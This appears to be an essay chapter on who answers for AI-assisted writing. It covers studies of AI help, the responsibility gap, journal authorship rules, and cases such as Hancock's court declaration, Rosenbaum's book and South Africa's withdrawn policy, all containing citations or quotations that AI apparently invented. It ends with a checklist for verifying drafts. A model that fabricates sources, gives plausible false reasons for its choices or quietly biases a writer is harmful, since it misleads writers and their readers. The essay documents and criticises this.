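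AI can help with forecasts too, which many warnings depend on. In "AI-Augmented Predictions" (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people forecast events with a language model's help. Their forecasts were 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a control group with a weaker model that offered no predictions. An assistant prompted to be overconfident and ignore how often such events usually happen helped nearly as much as one prompted to forecast well. Both may have supplied useful facts, or people may have forecast better because they had to discuss the question.

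Criticism from AI has also improved expert writing. Nitya Thakkar and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment on more than 20,000 peer reviews for a leading AI conference. A model pointed out vague or mistaken comments to some reviewers, and 27% of those who received this feedback revised their reviews. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. In a study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people redrafted emails after feedback from AI, and their scores rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But a language model did the grading, and because everyone received AI feedback, redrafting without it might have helped just as much.

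AI's effect on learning depends on the kind of help it gives. In an experiment in Turkish schools, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody could use AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

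Getting people to think about how they rely on AI may help a little. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that students who combined ChatGPT with a reflection exercise were less prone to self-serving explanations of their results. They averaged 0.21 on an index of this bias, compared with 0.42 for students who used ChatGPT freely. The index doesn't measure whether students made better decisions.

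Writers can't judge AI's help by whether it changed their minds, because AI changed people's minds in both the good results and the bad ones. The accuracy and balance of the information matter more. In the conspiracy experiment, the model responded to each person's reasons with facts that a fact-checker could confirm, while the biased writing assistants were designed to give people only one side.

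Who does the work also seems to matter. The students who received hints still had to solve the problems, and the peer reviewers still had to write their own reviews, but Röttger's writers received a finished paragraph and mostly left it unchanged. They had already rated the proposal, listed their reasons and written a paragraph themselves, so thinking first isn't enough to prevent distortion. The distortion was much smaller when the model worked from the writer's own paragraph than when it started from a list of reasons. These studies differ in many other ways, so a direct test would have to give different kinds of help to people writing about the same subject.

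Shumer says he used Claude for questions and criticism, and also for help with wording. The questions and criticism left most of the thinking to him, but the help with wording could have made him sound more certain than he was. Comparing his first draft with the published essay would show whether it did.

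## Who answers for the result, and what they must check

Anyone who publishes an AI-assisted warning has to answer for all of it, including changes a model made that she didn't notice. The model can't do this for her, because it loses nothing if the warning is wrong. But her name on the warning helps readers only if she checked the text before publishing it. Since 2024, a Stanford professor, a writer on media and a government department have published work on the dangers of AI that cited things nobody had written or said. Each could have found the errors by looking up the sources.

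### Answering for a text

A person is answerable for a text if readers can ask her for the reasons behind it, she has to correct its errors, and she bears the consequences if it is wrong. This is different from producing the text. Reagan answered for the Challenger speech, though Peggy Noonan wrote most of it.

NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a lawyer in Washington State who offered the court an expert's report containing invented citations. She eventually conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that the citations came from two AI tools, which she claimed not to understand. The experts had apparently not verified the citations. Although the expert hadn't invented them, the court excluded the report because they made the expert's opinions unreliable.

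The legal philosopher Antony Duff pointed out in *Answering for Crime* (2007) that a person can be answerable for something without being guilty, because she may have a perfectly good answer. If a writer relies on a study in a respected journal and the journal later retracts it, she still has to correct her article, but few people would blame her.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can leave nobody to answer for what they do. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued roughly as follows:

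1. People can fairly hold a machine's maker or operator responsible only if he is able to predict what it will do.
2. Nobody can predict, even in principle, what some learning machines will do.
3. So nobody can fairly hold the maker or operator of such a machine responsible for it.

Matthias thought society would have to either live with the gap or give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic. His argument is most persuasive for machines that act before anyone can step in. Robert Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). A weapon that picks the wrong target has done the harm by the time anyone reviews the choice.

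A paragraph on a screen is different, because someone still has to publish it. A writer can't predict which references a model will invent, but she can look up every reference before anyone else sees the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's gap as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible. By that standard, the writer has very little excuse for publishing an invented reference, since she can delete it first.

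Some gap remains, because even a careful check might not reveal that a model left out an important study or gradually made a writer more alarmed than the evidence justifies. Much like the writer with the retracted study, she would have to correct the error but wouldn't be much to blame for it. Someone who lets an AI agent publish text he hasn't seen has a weaker defence, because he chose not to check it.

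Developers may share the blame when their models invent references, and they can make this happen less often. But nobody at OpenAI knows why a particular essay cites a particular study, so a reader who wants to know has to ask the person who published the essay.

### Why a model can't be an author

Journals have had to settle this question in practice. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, or ICMJE, writes recommendations for medical journals. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

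- contributing substantially to the design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting the data;
- drafting the work or reviewing it critically;
- approving the final version;
- agreeing to be accountable for all of it, so that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

A language model could arguably meet the first two conditions but can't meet the last one, which is why ICMJE says chatbots should not be listed as authors. They can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, or COPE (2023), agrees, and adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

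A chatbot's willingness to answer questions and apologise for mistakes doesn't make it accountable for a paper. If a reader asks Claude why the paper left out certain data, Claude may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Its apology doesn't correct the published paper, and it has no career to lose. Its lack of legal status is less fundamental, because lawmakers could give AI systems some legal status, as they have for companies. But that alone wouldn't give a model any reason to care about being wrong.

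ICMJE's conditions could also leave a paper with no author at the highest level of assistance. Suppose a model designs a study, analyses the data and supplies the conclusion, and a person reads the paper carefully and approves it. The model can't be an author because it can't be accountable. The person may not qualify either, even if she promises to answer for the paper, because she contributed nothing substantial to the research.

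arXiv, the site where Kauk posted his survey of language models, spelled out its penalties in May 2026. FlowingData (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section. Authors take full responsibility for everything in a paper, he wrote, "irrespective of how the contents were generated." If there is incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check a model's output, they face a one-year ban. After that, Tay notes, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. The evidence could be a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or, as CERN Courier (2026) reports, a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

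Dietterich's reason was that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is sensible advice to readers, though it doesn't show that the paper's conclusion is false. An invented reference proves that nobody opened that source, which makes it more likely that nobody opened the others. But the rule catches only crude mistakes, because a model can misdescribe a real paper without leaving such proof. Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) say that even the crude mistakes may be too numerous to police.

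### "The author checked all outputs"

Kauk's single-author paper on models' statements about extinction includes a short acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5.5 assisted with coding, data analysis and writing, and that "the author checked all outputs." This disclosure is better than most because it names the model, lists the three kinds of work it assisted with, and includes the fact that a person looked at the results.

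The promise adds little to Kauk's responsibility, because he was already answerable for the paper as its author. But it means that if the paper contained an invented reference, he would have made a false statement about his own conduct as well as a mistake.

Readers can't tell what "checked" means, though. For code, it could mean reading every line, testing it on data with a known answer, or running it and seeing that the numbers looked sensible. For writing, it could mean correcting a draft by Claude or accepting a few suggestions about grammar. Kauk states in his contributions that he analysed the data and wrote the paper, which could be true in either case. He also doesn't say how many errors he found, though readers would learn a lot from the number. The ICMJE asks for a little more from authors in medical journals, who should explain how they used AI and describe any help with data analysis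 in the methods section.

Readers can check Kauk's result because he published the prompts, the models' raw answers, the data and the code. He read 344 model descriptions to decide which models to include, and the published data give his reason for each decision. Anyone who doubts the median of 10% can calculate it from the answers, but they should write their own code, because rerunning his would repeat any mistake in it.

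The interpretation is harder to check. If Claude suggested the sentence about what the models' agreement might mean, no file on GitHub would show whether Kauk had reached that view himself. Readers have to judge the sentence on its merits and, if the origin of the view matters to them, ask him.

### The expert on misinformation

Minnesota banned some uses of deepfakes (realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened) to influence elections. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, sued to overturn the law. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended it with written declarations from two professors, Jevin West and Jeff Hancock. Hancock, who directs Stanford's Social Media Lab, gave his evidence about the dangers of deepfakes in 2024.

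Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration. The declaration cited two academic articles that didn't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion* of January 2025. Hancock explained, according to GovTech, that the chatbot had apparently taken the word "cite" as an instruction. He usually checked the citations in his academic articles with reference software, but hadn't done so for this declaration, which he signed under penalty of perjury.

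Hancock admitted the errors and stood by his claims. Judge Laura Provinzino found his explanation plausible and didn't fault him for using AI in research, but she excluded the whole declaration and refused to consider a corrected one. She wrote that the fake sources had destroyed his credibility with the court. She accepted that Ellison's office hadn't known about them, but reminded its lawyers of their "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for what they file, and suggested that they may now have to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

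Hancock's argument did better than his testimony. The judge admitted West's declaration, and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by lawyers for the other side, says that West and Hancock had reached the same conclusion, that free speech was not enough to counteract deepfakes. The judge also refused to block the law while the case continued, and an appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026. This doesn't show that Hancock was right, because the judge didn't have to decide how dangerous deepfakes are. She ruled that the law didn't cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that Franson had waited too long to sue.

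According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Ellison proposed to correct the declaration by filing an identical one with only the invented references replaced. If Hancock could replace those sources without changing his opinion, the opinion can't have depended on them. It may still have been a good opinion, based on years of research, but the citations were misleading about where it came from.

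### The book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on truth, came out in May 2026 with a foreword by a Nobel Peace Prize winner. Within weeks, The New York Times found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed. According to *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the Miami Herald's reprint of that report, the technology journalist Kara Swisher said she never said the words the book attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations do not appear in the book they supposedly came from "and they are also wrong."

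Some of the errors were partly accurate. Meredith Broussard did say the words attributed to her, but on a radio programme, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. Lee McIntyre, who studies attacks on truth, confirmed part of a quotation but hadn't used the rest of the words, though he thought they were consistent with his work.

Rosenbaum had told readers in his acknowledgements that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He took "full responsibility" for the errors and promised to correct future editions. He also said they didn't diminish the book's larger questions, and that if the episode served as a warning about AI-assisted research, "that is why I wrote the book."

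Rosenbaum is right that the questions remain. Whether AI makes it harder to know what is true doesn't depend on whether Swisher compared a language model to a mirror. The errors are even decent evidence that his subject matters, since they show that convincing falsehoods from AI can end up in a published book. But his answers lose support wherever they relied on an invented authority. The Barrett quotations are the most serious case, because readers would have taken them for a psychologist's view of how emotions work, and she says that view is mistaken. If he deletes them, he will need real evidence for that part of the argument or have to drop it.

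### South Africa's AI policy

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment on April 10, 2026. The draft promoted the technology but also covered risks such as bias, job losses and misinformation, and it called for people to keep control over important AI decisions. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that at least 10% of the draft's academic references were fictitious. The news site News24 exposed the false references, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced on April 26 that he was withdrawing the draft. The withdrawal became official in June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

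Nobody has proved that AI invented the references, but Malatsi called this the "most plausible explanation" in a statement that Mondaq's *The Hallucinatory Irony Of It All* reproduces in full.

His office had gone over the substance of the policy but not its sources. "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," he said in an interview that iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* quotes, explaining that he had assumed officials would declare any use of AI. A quick spot check would probably have been enough. If 10% of a long list of references are fake, the chance of finding at least one by looking up n of them at random is about

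1 − 0.9ⁿ

This comes to 65% for ten references and 90% for 22. One official could have done that in an afternoon.

Malatsi answered for the draft by withdrawing it and explaining himself to Parliament. The officials who worked on it may face worse consequences. Zawya's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* reports that two were suspended while an investigation continued. The country was affected too, because the World Bank left it off a map of economies with a national AI strategy. The department told Parliament that a new draft should reach the Cabinet in November 2026, but Malatsi later gave a deadline of March 2027, as Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*.

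The policy's main ideas will probably survive. Malatsi said that much of the content hadn't faced significant challenge, and the law firm Fasken, in the article on Mondaq, expected no major change of direction because the draft built on a 2024 government framework. That doesn't make the ideas good, and DLA Piper had other complaints, including that the draft didn't explain who would pay for a proposed compensation fund.

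An expert panel is now reviewing the draft, and part of its job is to replace the flawed citations. The panel could easily repeat Ellison's mistake by looking for real studies to support existing sentences. It would do better to ask what the evidence shows and then decide whether to keep each sentence.

### A real number in a false sentence

Invented sources are easy to detect, but misstatements of real sources are harder to catch. Suppose the hospital doctor wants to say how fast AI is improving, and her model drafts the sentence "AI capabilities double every 89 days." The number comes from "Time Horizon 1.1", which METR published in January 2026, so checking that the source exists would not reveal a problem.

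METR's figure is about the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same ones, and estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024.

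The draft therefore gets the quantity wrong. A model that can handle four-hour tasks isn't twice as capable in general as one that can handle two-hour tasks, and it may be no better at sorting patients. The draft also leaves out the 50% success rate, an omission Marcus criticized in Shumer's essay. And by saying that capabilities "double", it assumes that a trend among past models will hold for future ones.

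It also uses the fastest estimate. Later in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both put the doubling time at about four months. The difference may not sound like much, but it adds up quickly:

growth in a year = 2^(days in a year ÷ days to double)

The length of task grows about 17-fold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, and 8-fold if it doubles every four months. After two years, the growth is about 295-fold or 64-fold, so the choice of estimate changes the prediction by a factor of more than four.

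A better sentence would be: "In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months." If the doctor has room, she should add that METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes. The new version is less dramatic and shows that the figure has little to do with triage, so she may decide to cut it.

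### What to check, and in what order

The doctor would have caught every problem in that sentence by working through six steps. She needs all six steps if a model drafted her article or supplied its arguments. If the model only corrected her commas, she only needs to compare the two versions and check that no "may" has become "will".

She should write down her own view before giving the model the subject. For the pace of AI, she might write "improving fast, but I don't know the rate, and I'm not sure it matters for hospitals". When the draft gives a precise rate with no caveats, she can see that it claims more than she believed. She has to write the note first because people who have worked with a biased assistant may misremember what they used to think. The note won't help if her original view was wrong or if she never rereads it. The British writers who had already put their opinions in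 their own words still left most of the AI's paragraphs unedited.

Next she should open every source and find the passage that supports her claim. This would have caught Hancock's missing articles, Barrett's quotations and the fictitious references in South Africa. It would also have shown that METR was measuring task length. Asking the model whether the source is real doesn't count, nor does finding the same quotation on another website, which may also have got it from a model. If she can't find where a living person said something, she can ask them, as The New York Times asked Swisher. At five minutes each, 60 sources would take her five hours. She could still miss a study the model left out, or repeat an error in a source she has read correctly.

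That is why the doctor should then look for the strongest opposing case. She can ask a model for it, since she will be checking its answers. Asking "What would someone say who thinks 89 days is too fast?" should lead her to the four-month estimates. Asking "Why might this not apply to hospitals?" should bring up the difference between METR's tasks and a ward full of patients. This is a good way to find cherry-picked evidence in the first draft. But a model may miss what an experienced nurse would notice at once, so she should also show the article to a colleague who disagrees with her.

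She should close the model and explain her argument aloud to someone who can interrupt. If she says "AI is improving quickly, so hospitals should slow down" and can't explain why one follows from the other, she has found a step that the model wrote and she never understood. Readers will ask for her reasons, so this is the best test of whether she can answer for them. It doesn't reliably show whether those reasons are true, because people can explain something false very well, and a view she picked up from the model will by now feel like her own.

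The fifth step is to tell readers what the model did, so that they know which parts to examine. She might write "A model found some of my sources and drafted two sections from my notes, and I opened every source." Readers may trust her less as a result. Disclosure doesn't correct errors, and readers usually can't verify it. Malatsi said that relying on AI in research "is only unethical when it's not declared", but Rosenbaum declared it and still published invented quotations. Disclosure may still improve the article, because someone about to write "I opened every source" has a good reason to open any they skipped.

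She should sign last, with her real name or a pseudonym she has used for years. She should also say where to send corrections and be ready to publish them. Signing can't catch an error, as Hancock found out, or repair one that has already misled a hospital. Before she signs, she should cut any sentence she couldn't defend to a reader.
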